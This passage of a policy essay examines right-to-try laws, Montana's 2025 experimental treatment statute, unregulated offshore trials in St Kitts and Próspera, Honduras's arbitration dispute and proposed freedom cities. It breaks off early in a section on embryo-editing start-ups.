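Right-to-try laws let patients obtain treatments that the drug regulator has not approved. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Phoenix, drafted a model law for dying patients in 2014. As of 2026, a Montana statute descended from that model in principle allows a healthy adult to buy an experimental anti-ageing treatment from a licensed clinic.

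### Expanded access and the Goldwater bill

Dying patients could get unapproved drugs long before 2014. Under a programme called expanded access, or compassionate use, a doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug and, if the manufacturer agrees, applies to the FDA. An ethics committee has to agree too. In an emergency, the FDA can give permission by telephone. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the FDA allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests made between 2012 and 2015.

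That rate leaves out patients whose doctors didn't apply because of the paperwork. The FDA estimated that the old application took 100 hours. In 2015, as states considered right-to-try bills, the agency proposed a form for single patients that takes about 45 minutes. The right-to-try campaign probably deserves some credit for the shorter form.

The Goldwater Institute wanted doctors to be able to give patients experimental drugs without asking the FDA. Colorado passed the first version of the institute's bill in May 2014, and about 40 states had one by 2018. Montana's Democratic governor signed the state's version in 2015, according to the institute's *Montana Becomes 13th State to Allow Terminally Ill to Access Investigational Medications* (2015). The Montana law covered terminally ill people who had considered the approved treatments, had a recommendation from a doctor or other qualified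 provider, and had signed a consent form. The drug had to have completed phase 1, the small early trials of dose and safety, and still be in an FDA-approved trial. The company could refuse to supply the drug, or charge what it cost to make.

These laws achieved little on their own. *Montana Set to Become a "Wild West" Hub for Experimental Medical Treatments* (2025), from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that federal law generally prohibits access to investigational drugs that the FDA has not approved. Even if a state promises not to punish doctors, it can't exempt companies from federal law.

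Congress removed part of this obstacle with the Right to Try Act, which Trump signed on 30 May 2018. To qualify, a patient must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor for doing so. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial and still be in active development.

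If all these conditions are met, the FDA does not decide whether the patient should take the drug, or at what dose. Under expanded access, by contrast, the agency asks for changes in roughly one request in ten, often to the dose or the monitoring. The FDA also does not help patients or companies work out whether a drug qualifies for right-to-try. Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule* reported that under the agency's proposed rule, companies would not have to look actively for serious side effects. The FDA normally can't use a bad outcome to delay or refuse the drug's approval unless it needs that outcome to judge safety. Patients can sue the company or the doctor only for serious misconduct such as gross negligence, and they can't sue a company for refusing to provide the drug.

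Few companies have agreed to supply drugs under right-to-try laws. They must report to the FDA every year, and the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs supplied by the end of 2022 and 21 in all by the end of 2024. The agency does not publish the number of patients, so an exact comparison with expanded access is impossible, but that older programme handled well over a thousand requests a year.

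Right-to-try laws let companies supply experimental drugs but give them little reason to do so. A small company may have made only enough of a drug for its trial. Under the federal act it can recover its direct costs but can't make a profit, and a death outside the trial could still frighten investors. Companies that do want to help already had expanded access, through which the FDA almost always grants permission and also advises on dosing.

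Matthew Bellina, a former Navy pilot with the nerve disease ALS, is one of four patients named in the act's full title. He used the act to obtain NurOwn, a therapy that its maker grows from the patient's own bone marrow cells, and he said it helped him. In 2020 the company's phase 3 trial found no significant benefit over a placebo. NurOwn may still have helped Bellina, but neither he nor his doctors could know whether it had.

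### Montana drops the terminal illness

The campaign's next supporters were more interested in ageing than in terminal disease. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, which lobbies for research and policy to extend healthy life, announced in *Montana State Senator Introduces Bill Expanding the Right to Try Act* (2023) that it had helped draft a bill for Kenneth Bogner, a Republican state senator. The Montana Legislature's *SB 422* (2023) removed the requirement that a patient be terminally ill. It passed by 81 votes to 19 in the House and 38 to 12 in the Senate, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), a states' rights group.

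The 2023 act made every patient eligible for experimental treatments but gave companies no commercial reason to provide them. Bogner's next bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025), gave companies that commercial reason.

| | Montana, 2015 | Montana, 2023 | Montana, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Terminally ill | Anyone | Anyone, including people seeking "desired health outcomes" |
| Evidence | Phase 1 completed and an FDA-approved trial under way | Same | Phase 1 completed, and either an FDA-approved trial under way or a safety record from a "qualified medical institution" |
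| Price | Cost of the drug | Same | Whatever buyer and seller agree |
| Suppliers | Manufacturers | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, clinicians and health facilities, including licensed treatment centres |
| Risks on the consent form | Best, worst and likeliest outcomes; new or worse symptoms; earlier death | Same, minus earlier death | Best, worst and likeliest outcomes |

In 2023 Montana legislators removed the warning that a treatment "could hasten death" from the consent form, and in 2025 they removed the one about new or worse symptoms. A conscientious doctor would cover both risks under "worst outcomes", but the law no longer requires either specific warning, even though it now covers people who are not ill and so have more to lose.

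Under the 2025 act, a business that wants to run an experimental treatment centre pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and $5,000 a year to renew it. The state must decide within 90 days. Centres may take payment in "digital and alternative currencies", and their direct agreements with patients fall outside the insurance code. Insurers may pay for treatment but don't have to. Licensing boards may not discipline clinicians solely for recommending or providing a treatment under the act.

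Each centre must also spend 2% of its net annual profits on free experimental treatment for qualifying Montana residents, or pay the same amount into a fund that helps people on modest incomes buy health insurance. This is a small duty. A centre that made a profit of $1 million would owe $20,000, perhaps less than the price of one treatment, and a centre that made no profit would owe nothing.

Children can also receive treatment if a parent or guardian signs, which is hard to reconcile with the law's justification that adults may choose risks for themselves. Bogner himself introduced a bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 353* (2025), to limit minors' access to treatment to those who are terminally ill, but it died in May 2025, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

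SB 535 passed less easily than its predecessor. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reported that it failed in the House before members revived it and passed it by one vote. According to Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State*, Niklas Anzinger helped word the bill. Anzinger runs an investment firm and a private community in Honduras with a gene therapy clinic. "I have no ties to Montana," he said in MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). Dylan Livingston, who leads the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, argued that the law would keep treatments in the United States that Americans now travel abroad to get.

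### Review boards and the first applicants

The statute left most of the safeguards to officials. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), which took effect on 25 July, requires every centre to use a review board of at least five people, including a Montana doctor, an expert in clinical data and an ethicist. Members may not have a financial interest in the centre, but it may pay them for their work. They must weigh the risks and benefits of each treatment protocol, approve it before anyone receives the treatment, and publish safety and outcome figures at least once a year. Centres must report serious adverse events to the state within five days.

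This is much more supervision than the phrase "right to try" suggests, and a good board might scrutinise a given treatment more carefully than would happen under the federal act, which has no reviewer. But centres choose their boards, and Duane Morris' *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026) warned that oversight might vary in rigour across the state. The department also interpreted "qualified medical institution" to include places under foreign regulators, provided their evidence is equivalent to a phase 1 trial and their standards are comparable. A treatment tested abroad could therefore reach Montana without an FDA trial.

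A company pays $12,500 to apply to the newly established board, according to *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (Hamzelou, 2026). Hamzelou reported in July that the first clinic would probably be running around the end of the year. The board had approved its first drug by early September, and Anzinger expected at least ten submissions over the following year.

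Federal law may still be a serious problem for these businesses. The 2018 act protects sales at cost to people with life-threatening diseases, while Montana allows sales to anyone at any price. A company that ships an unapproved longevity drug to a healthy customer would be relying on the FDA not to act. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls Montana's law the most important innovation in drug approval of his lifetime and describes the Trump administration as supportive. But in Marginal Revolution's *Montana's SB535 and a Potential Biotech Renaissance in America* (2026), he asks the FDA to clarify the boundary between state and federal power "favorably", which suggests it is not yet clear. A later administration could take a different view.

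No state had copied the whole Montana model by July 2026, when Hamzelou called it unique. Florida has a narrower law that lets doctors market and give unapproved stem cell therapies for orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain. Other states have passed laws that supporters call "Right to Try 2.0", which cover treatments designed for a single patient's genes. The Electric counted six passed between 2022 and the spring of 2025. These laws drop the phase 1 requirement, since a treatment made for one person can't go through an ordinary trial, but they generally apply to people with severe or life-threatening illnesses.

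### May an informed adult take the risk?

The surgeon Jeffrey Singer makes the case for consent in Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026). His example is AMT-130, uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Surgeons drill small holes in the skull and inject a harmless virus deep into the brain. The virus carries genetic material that reduces production of the protein that damages brain cells. Over three years, patients on the higher dose declined about 75% more slowly than similar untreated patients in a database. Singer grants that scientists have legitimate questions about the treatment, but he denies that those questions entitle the FDA to stop informed patients and their doctors from going ahead.

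The philosopher Jessica Flanigan gave the argument its fullest form in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even when refusal means certain death, because the patient's body and life are at stake and the patient knows best what matters in that life. Flanigan argues that the same reason supports a right to take a drug. Two people with Huntington's could read the same data and reasonably disagree about brain surgery. One might accept it for a small chance of seeing a child grow up, while the other might want the remaining good years undisturbed, so a regulator who decides for both must be wrong about one of them.

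American courts have not accepted this argument as constitutional law. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no fundamental right to drugs that have passed only phase 1, which is one reason campaigners turned to legislatures. But it is a good argument about what the law should be, and it seems to me stronger than most regulators acknowledge when a patient has a fatal disease and no other treatment.

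In Singer's example, AMT-130 already appears to meet the conditions of the 2018 act, so uniQure could probably supply it to some patients without asking the FDA. But a right to try doesn't require the company to supply the drug, so a patient's consent isn't enough to get it.

The argument depends on patients being informed, but little is known about a drug after phase 1. Hamzelou notes that some of these trials involve as few as 10 healthy people. If a drug seriously harmed one user in ten, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten volunteers would be seriously harmed. Phase 1 trials provide even less evidence about benefit. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 only about 15% of drugs entering phase 2 eventually won approval.

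Advocates answer that a person can understand and accept uncertainty. A patient told "this probably won't work, and nobody knows how dangerous it is" has heard the truth. This argument is convincing for a dying patient but much weaker for a healthy 50-year-old buying a drug to slow ageing, who risks decades of good life and could not tell whether the drug had worked.

A harder problem is that the seller usually knows more than the buyer. Suppose a cure would be worth $200,000 to a patient. At a 15% chance of success, and ignoring side effects, the treatment is worth $30,000. But companies with promising phase 2 results can raise money and continue towards approval, so those that sell early may have the weaker drugs. If those drugs have a 5% chance of success, the treatment is worth $10,000, and the patient can't tell which kind of company is selling it. Science-Based Medicine's *Montana's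 new "right to try"* warned that the state's rules give unscrupulous people a chance to profit.

Defenders of Montana's law can point to the review board, the published outcomes and the requirement for a clinician's recommendation. Patients can still sue a centre that fails to take reasonable care. These are real protections, but the statute does not stop the recommending clinician from working for the centre. The federal act, by contrast, bars the manufacturer from paying the certifying doctor for the certificate.

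The state's treatment of disclosure is harder to defend. During the consultation, people asked the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services to require phase 1 results in the consent process, forms written at a sixth-grade reading level, a plain explanation of the limits on suing, and standards for advertising. The department declined all four and replied that patients are responsible for understanding the form before they sign it. None of these requirements would have stopped an adult from taking any risk. Someone who believes in informed consent should want all of them, and rejecting them helps sellers more than patients.

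Paid access can also draw patients away from the trials that would show whether a treatment works. In the 1990s American doctors gave more than 20,000 women with breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow or blood stem cells. Women who could get the transplant outside a trial had little reason to have their treatment chosen at random, so the randomised trials filled slowly and enrolled only about 1,000 of them. Results from 1999 onwards showed that the transplants did not help women live longer than ordinary chemotherapy did, and some women had died of the treatment.

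Insurers paid for many of those transplants, but Montana's customers will mostly pay for themselves, so there should be far fewer of them. Companies also control the supply and can turn away buyers who qualify for their trials. The federal act has been used so rarely that it can hardly have harmed recruitment, and it covers only patients who cannot join a trial. Montana's law has no such condition. That may not matter for a common disease, but a trial for a rare one could struggle to recruit if a few dozen patients bought the drug instead.

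Tabarrok argues instead that early sales could pay for later trials, since small companies often run out of money before they can prove anything. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting a new drug's approval cost $19 million, so a company that made a $25,000 profit on each patient would need 760 buyers to fund one. Finding that many is possible for a popular longevity treatment but unlikely for a rare disease. Montana's law also doesn't require companies to spend the money on trials. The department refused a request to make centres coordinate with companies running FDA trials of the same treatments, saying that centres "are not intended to be directly tied to FDA trials".

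## Trials moved offshore: St Kitts and Próspera

Montana changed its law so that patients could buy unapproved treatments. Others have avoided the FDA by leaving the country. In 2016 an American company tested a herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, whose government says nobody asked its permission. Since then several start-ups have gone to Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, where a company can choose which country's rules to follow or write its own.

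### The herpes vaccine trial

William Halford, a researcher at Southern Illinois University's medical school, made a vaccine from live, weakened herpes virus. He hoped it would help people who already had genital herpes by prompting a stronger immune response. In 2011 he learned that he had a rare nasal cancer, and he doubted he would live long enough to take the vaccine through the usual trials. Halford, who had a doctorate but was not a physician, injected himself with it more than two dozen times. He also apparently tested it on at least 15 other people between 2011 and 2014, according to a federal letter that Illinois Times obtained, and gave some of the injections in hotel rooms.

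In 2015 he founded a company, Rational Vaccines, with a Hollywood filmmaker named Agustín Fernández. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* gives the fullest account of the trial that followed. Between April and August 2016, 20 Americans and Britons with herpes flew to St Kitts in two groups of ten. Each was to have three injections over three months, in a house rather than a clinic. The company offered some of them their travel costs and an extra $500 if they finished. No ethics committee reviewed the trial and the FDA had no part in it, which Halford acknowledged in the consent forms. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, couldn't think of another case in which American researchers had gone abroad without setting up an ethics board, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*.

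Some participants soon felt ill. A web developer in his twenties said one dose left him with tiredness, ringing in his ears and slurred speech, and that the symptoms had not gone away a year later. A woman from Colorado described numbness after her second injection, followed by a 30-day outbreak of herpes. Halford attributed the man's symptoms to a cold and the woman's to a mosquito-borne virus. The consent form promised a year of follow-up, but Halford stopped sending questionnaires to two people who said they had been dropped from the trial.

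That October the company announced "stunning reductions in herpes symptoms" among the 17 people who had completed the course. A journal rejected Halford's paper in December, and one of its reviewers wrote that the data demonstrated neither safety nor efficacy. The reviewer was right, and nobody in the trial had received a placebo. Some of the 17 would probably have improved anyway, because herpes outbreaks come and go, they usually become rarer over the years, and people tend to volunteer for a trial when their symptoms are at their worst. The 17 also exclude the three participants who didn't finish, at least two of whom reported being harmed.

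The vaccine may still have worked for some people. Richard Mancuso, who had 25 to 30 outbreaks a year before the trial, told Illinois Times that he went 15 months without one and now has three or four a year. The company says outbreaks among the 17 fell from more than 24 a year to one or two. If the effect is anywhere near that large, Halford could have shown it with the same 20 people by giving ten the vaccine and ten a placebo.

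### Who paid, and who answered for it

Peter Thiel did not pay for the trial, which ended in August 2016. The company announced his investment firm's pledge at a press conference in April 2017. Reports of the amount differ. Caribbean News Service attributed $7 million to Thiel Capital and Founders Fund, a related firm, while KFF Health News attributed the same sum to a group of investors that included Thiel. The company's chief executive later said Thiel had contributed $5 million of the $42 million raised. Thiel declined to discuss it. His investment still rewarded what Halford had done, because the St Kitts trial was the main human evidence the company could show investors. Another investor, the retired banker Bartley Madden, called the project "a test case" that would make Americans demand action on the FDA.

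The trial was a poor test of permissionless innovation, partly because St Kitts has an ethics committee that is supposed to review medical research. The country's health ministry said that nobody had approached any of the responsible authorities, according to Scientific American's *Offshore Herpes Vaccine Trial under Investigation*, and the government opened an inquiry. Fernández said Halford had told him that he spoke to local officials. Halford ignored the rules of both countries, so his trial doesn't test Thierer's case for regulatory arbitrage either.

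The response to the harms afterwards was no more effective. KFF Health News' *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action* reported that three people sued Rational Vaccines in March 2018, two of them from the St Kitts trial and one whom Halford had injected in Illinois. A month later the FDA opened a criminal investigation, according to BioSpace's *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation into Rational Vaccines Over Unauthorized Herpes Research*. More than four years later, Illinois Times reported that the lawsuit was still pending, no prosecutor had brought charges, and St Kitts had published no findings. The FDA had said it has no jurisdiction over foreign trials that don't seek its approval, although it could act on injections given in Illinois.

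Halford died in June 2017, and his company said it didn't know where he had made the vaccine. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants lawsuits to replace prior approval. To win damages, an injured patient has to show what was in the syringe and that it caused the injury. Regulators make companies keep records that would help prove this, and a company that avoids the regulator may not have them.

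In a statement that October, Rational Vaccines (2017) promised to run future trials to international standards. In February 2026 *Update on RVx*, from the British patient group Herpes Viruses Association, reported that the still-experimental vaccine was now on sale for €12,000 at a clinic in Munich and $9,000 at the GARM clinic in Próspera. The group was repeating what it had heard at an online event with the company and the clinic, including the assurance that every patient treated had shown some improvement, but KFF Health News had interviewed participants who said the opposite.

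### How a company in Próspera chooses its rules

Próspera is one of several zones that Honduras created under a 2013 law. The law lets a zone set its own taxes, run its own courts for civil disputes and write most of its own regulations, while national criminal law still applies. Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company founded by the businessman Erick Brimen, obtained approval for its zone in 2017 and opened it in 2020. The zone covered 600 acres and had about 200 residents when Spear's, a British wealth magazine, visited. Thiel has only a stake in it, through a venture fund that he backs, although headlines often call it his.

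Próspera's pitch to medical companies, *The World's Most Flexible Jurisdiction for Health & Biotech*, promises to get products to market 10 to 100 times faster than elsewhere. At 100 times faster, a process that takes ten years in the United States would take about five weeks.

In *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, Frazee tells prospective residents that a company in a regulated industry such as health care has four choices.

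| Choice | What the company must follow | Who must agree, besides its insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed rules | The industry's rules in Honduras or another approved country | Nobody |
| Existing custom rules | A regulation Próspera has already adopted, such as its Medical Innovation and Safety Regulation | Nobody |
| New custom rules | A regulation the company writes itself | The zone's council of trustees and its technical secretary |
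| Common law | A general duty to take reasonable care | Nobody |

The approved list for health care includes more than thirty places, from the United States and Japan to Dubai and El Salvador. A company that borrows American rules doesn't need American permits, but it must show in good faith that it meets the standards behind those rules, for instance by hiring a retired inspector to confirm it. A company that writes its own rules must persuade the council that they protect people's legal rights at least as well as the alternatives do, but it can start work under them while the council decides. Common law is the default and the riskiest choice for the company, because anyone it wrongfully injures can recover three times the damages, partly from its owners and managers.

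Frazee, in *Health Industry Regulation*, adds that doctors may use any drug or device that one of the approved countries has authorised. Libertarians have long wanted the FDA to recognise foreign approvals. For drugs, this is probably the most defensible part of Próspera's system, since another competent regulator has already looked at the evidence. Clinics must also tell patients which rules they operate under, and the zone's law presumes them liable for battery if they fail to obtain informed consent.

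In practice, an insurer decides whether a company in Próspera can run a trial of something no country has approved. Frazee's summary of the health rules mentions no drug agency and no compulsory ethics committee. A health company must hold cover of $500,000 a year before it opens, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that has unreasonably high risks or lacks qualified staff. Until competitors arrive, the seller is the Próspera Insurance Company, which is affiliated with the zone's administration. It can first issue a temporary policy with close supervision, then a permanent one with written standards. Its auditor inspects the health company at least once a year, and between inspections an expert hired by the health company certifies that it is complying.

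Próspera does require prior approval, but from an insurer instead of a government agency. The idea has merit. An insurer loses money on injuries but also loses business if it turns away safe customers, so it has more reason than the FDA to balance the two kinds of error.

But the insurer has too little money at stake for this to work well with gene therapy. Its annual premium can't exceed $7,080, about 1.4% of the sum it insures, so it can't charge a dangerous company enough to reflect the risk. If five patients suffered serious injuries in one year, the policy would provide at most $100,000 each. It also covers only claims made while it is in force. A patient who developed cancer eight years after treatment might find that the company had closed and its policy had lapsed. Even a patient who claimed in time would have to prove what caused the illness, and the zone's trials make that hard.

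### Minicircle and Unlimited Bio

Minicircle, a start-up from Austin, Texas, sells a gene therapy intended to raise the level of follistatin, a protein that lets muscles grow larger. A doctor injects small rings of DNA called plasmids, which carry instructions for making the protein. They enter some of the patient's cells but don't alter the patient's chromosomes. Fortune (2023) reported a price of $25,000. The company gave free treatment to its best-known customer, Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends heavily on trying to avoid aging.

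The registry entry for the company's first trial, *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*, lists 43 participants, a start date of August 2022 and an end date of August 2023. MedPath, a trial database, lists a single group, so everyone received the therapy. According to Syfrah, another listing, staff at the GARM clinic watched participants briefly after the injection, took blood again three months later, and provided an online form for reporting side effects.

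Minicircle released its results as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. The consumer health site Gene Food reports that follistatin in the blood roughly doubled, body fat fell, and participants tested as younger on an epigenetic clock, which estimates biological age from chemical marks on DNA. The GARM clinic gives the injections, and according to the preprint, a review board at the clinic approved the trial. The preprint does not identify the board.

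The three results deserve different amounts of trust. Follistatin levels in healthy adults don't normally double by themselves, so comparing each person's blood before and after treatment gives decent evidence that the plasmids work as intended. The loss of body fat is much less convincing, because people who fly to Honduras for an experimental muscle treatment may well also start to diet or exercise harder. Epigenetic clocks give slightly different readings from one test to the next, and nobody has shown that lowering the reading lengthens a person's life. The trial used two kinds of clock and also measured fat and lean mass, and the more things a trial measures, the more likely one of them is to improve by chance.

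A trial of 43 people can reveal common and immediate safety problems. If a side effect affects one person in 50, there is a 42% chance (0.98^43) that none of the 43 will have it. Problems that take years to appear would not show up within three months.

Cost does not excuse the missing control group, because a placebo injection of salt water is cheap. Minicircle could have given one to half the volunteers and offered them the real treatment three months later. A participant who runs the longevity site Fight Aging! defended the trial in *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy* (2023) as a responsible, low-cost experiment on well-informed volunteers, and complained about the enormous expense that regulation adds elsewhere. He has a point about expense, but he had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the libertarian argument for trial and error depends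 on other people being able to learn from the errors.

Minicircle has since moved on to klotho, a protein linked to ageing and brain function. A trial of 24 healthy volunteers was recruiting in February 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*. Center for Genetics and Society's *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* reported that the company opened a customer waiting list before any rigorous trial had tested the treatment. The article quotes the ethicist Christopher Gyngell, who warned that continuously producing an extra protein might have serious effects that appear only after about five years. In another trial, which combines klotho with follistatin, volunteers have the injections in Roatán and take some of their cognitive tests in the United States. CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin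 Gene Therapy* notes that the treatment site is outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

Unlimited Bio, which incorporated in Próspera in 2024, is running a smaller, riskier trial. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, wants to combine several gene therapies into a treatment for ageing, and credits the zone's loose rules with making this possible, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (2025). The trial is for 12 healthy people aged 45 to 75. They receive the follistatin gene inside a harmless virus, and some also receive a plasmid that promotes the growth of blood vessels. DecenTrialz's *CALM-AF-AI* describes the trial as non-randomised and open-label, meaning that everyone knows who is getting which treatment. The trial was still recruiting, so it had no results.

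A virus usually delivers a gene more effectively than a plasmid, but the immune system responds with antibodies that can stop similar gene therapies from working later. A healthy volunteer who one day needs such a therapy for a disease might not be able to have it. With 12 people divided between two treatments, the trial could detect a frequent, severe reaction but could hardly show that the combination slows ageing. Pharmaceutical Technology found other gene therapy developers sceptical of the science, and noted that nobody knows whether the FDA or its European counterpart would accept data from the zone. If they won't, companies could still sell treatments in Próspera, but trials there wouldn't get those treatments to people elsewhere any faster.

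### The $10.7 billion claim

The zones were politically contentious from the beginning. In October 2012 Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the scheme. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges responsible, officially over a different ruling, and in 2013 it amended the constitution and passed a new law. The president of Congress was Juan Orlando Hernández, who went on to promote the zones as president of the country. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking. (Trump pardoned him in December 2025.)

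Xiomara Castro won the 2021 presidential election after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress unanimously repealed the law in April 2022. Congress never completed the matching constitutional change, which needed a second vote in the next session. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

Próspera had already filed a claim for about $10.7 billion in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration court. That is close to a third of Honduras's annual output, or roughly $1,000 for every Honduran. Most of the claim is for profit the company says it would have earned over the coming decades. It bases the claim on a trade agreement between the United States and Central America and on promises that its legal position would remain stable for 50 years.

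Honduras withdrew from ICSID in August 2024, but cases that investors had already begun continued. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's argument that Próspera should have gone through Honduran courts first. A new government, friendlier to foreign business, later decided to rejoin. *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026) reports that membership took effect on 16 August 2026. *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (El Heraldo, 2026) reports that the head of the central bank said membership would provide clear rules. The return matters mainly to future investors, since Próspera's claim had survived the withdrawal.

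The return has not brought the zones back either. They were still legally void in September, as Cruz (2026) noted in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. Próspera continues to operate because it believes its guarantees outlast the repeal. In June, *Próspera* (2026), from the Chilean news site El Mostrador, described it as consolidating its hold on its land in Roatán while the claim moved forward. The tribunal had not announced an award by then. Any award may be well below the full sum, since arbitrators often grant much less than investors ask for, and some claims fail entirely. In October another ICSID tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim against Honduras by the Mexican company JLL Capital, according to Sarmiento (2026), in *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional*. That dispute was separate and is a poor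 guide to how Próspera's will end.

### The network state and the people who stay put

Thiel hoped in 2009 that technology would let libertarians escape politics. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set out a plan for doing so in his 2022 book *The Network State*. In his plan, people who share a moral commitment first form a community online. They learn to act together, pool their money and buy property in many places, from single houses to whole neighbourhoods, until the community is large and rich enough for an existing government to recognise it as a state. Medicine is one of his main examples. A group that wanted a diet without sugar could just buy houses together, but a group that rejected the FDA's authority over its members' bodies would need some government to recognise its right to do so.

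Srinivasan went to Próspera for Vitalia, a temporary settlement whose goal was to "make death optional", according to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*. Niklas Anzinger, who later helped draft Montana's law, co-founded Vitalia.

Srinivasan's case for exit is mostly about consent. In a democracy, 51% of voters can impose a law on the other 49%, who never agreed to it. In a community that people join by choice, everyone has accepted the rules, and anyone who stops liking them can leave. Moving also does more for an individual than voting, because one vote almost never changes drug policy, while someone who flies to Roatán comes under a different policy the same day. And if many small communities try different rules, others can see which ones work.

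The last of these claims would be the most valuable to outsiders, but Próspera has so far done little to support it. Trials without control groups can't show whether its treatments work, or therefore whether its rules do. Hirschman, who distinguished exit from voice, feared that exit would weaken voice because the people most able to improve an institution would be the first to leave it, though Anzinger's work in Montana is a counterexample.

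The consent argument is sound for the people who move to Próspera, but it doesn't cover the Hondurans who already lived there or the ten million others whose government gave up some of its powers. The 2013 law didn't require a local vote in thinly populated areas, and people in Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, say they didn't understand what was coming. They feared that the zone would take their land, which the company says it will never do. When Hondurans objected by electing a president who opposed the zones and a Congress that repealed the law, the company responded with a claim that taxpayers may have to pay. Residents who dislike Próspera's rules can go home, but Honduran taxpayers have no similar way to avoid paying for an award.

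Próspera's defenders can answer that an elected Congress also passed the 2013 law, and that the country has gained from it. According to Frazee's summary, most employees in the zone must earn at least 10% more than the national minimum wage. A poor country with a record of political upheaval may also need to make promises that later governments can't break without penalty, because few people will build a clinic or a port if the next government can freely abolish the rules they relied on.

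That is a good reason for Honduras to repay what investors spent in reliance on its promise, but a much weaker reason to pay them for decades of expected profit from a city that hardly exists yet. If one Congress can promise something for 50 years and attach a penalty worth a third of national income, voters keep the formal right to change the law but can't use it in practice.

The claim also puts techno-libertarians in an awkward position, because they object to worldwide authorities that nobody can escape but are asking one to overrule the legislature and highest court of a small country. ICSID is a form of global governance. It rests on a treaty with more than 150 member states, all of which must treat its awards as binding, and its enforcement is stronger than that of any international rule on biotechnology.

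The usual reply is that arbitration enforces promises and doesn't make laws. Honduras voluntarily joined the court, signed the trade agreement and offered the guarantees, and Próspera says it only wants the country to honour them. On this view, the tribunal restrains a government, whereas the bodies libertarians fear would help governments restrain individuals. The distinction is real and makes the position more coherent than critics usually allow. But treaties on weapons and disease also rest on the consent of states, so consent alone can't explain why this tribunal is acceptable and those treaties are not. Libertarians seem to object less to global governance itself than to what it is used for, and a Honduran voter could reasonably object to its use here.

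### Freedom cities

In March 2023 Trump, then campaigning to return to office, proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. He talked mainly about homes, industry and flying cars. After his inauguration in 2025, people from Próspera helped lobby for a version closer to Próspera itself. Their group, the Freedom Cities Coalition, wanted zones where companies could work without prior approval from federal agencies. Próspera's chief of staff, Trey Goff, mentioned anti-ageing trials as one possible use.

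Próspera's approach would be harder to apply on American soil, because a clinic in Nevada, unlike one in Roatán, would be subject to the FDA and federal drug law. The coalition considered legislation, executive orders and agreements between states. But neither a state nor a president can waive the 1962 law's requirement for proof of efficacy, so Congress would have to change that law, at least for the zones.

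Going through Congress would answer much of the democratic objection, because the legislature that created the zones would represent the people living around them and could close them again. It would also remove some of the legal protection that attracted investors to Honduras, since American companies generally can't use investment treaties against their own government. If a later Congress abolished a freedom city, its developers would have to seek compensation in American courts. Far more patients could also come. A trip to Roatán takes a passport and usually a good deal of money, which has kept the number of people at risk in Próspera small, while a clinic outside Las Vegas would be within a few hours' drive of millions of people.

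## Start-ups that want to edit human embryos

Editing an embryo puts the risk on a child who doesn't exist yet and on that child's descendants, whereas adults who fly to Roatán for a gene therapy take the risk themselves. Three American start-ups emerged in 2025 with plans to develop embryo editing. Two have since closed, and the founder of one of those has started another start-up.

### How embryo editing works and how it fails

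Embryo editing begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A doctor collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs, and laboratory staff fertilise the mature ones. After about a day each embryo divides into two cells, then four, then eight. By day five or six a few have become blastocysts, hollow balls of cells with an inner clump that will form the fetus and an outer layer that will form the placenta. Staff can take a few cells from the outer layer to test their genes before the parents choose an embryo.

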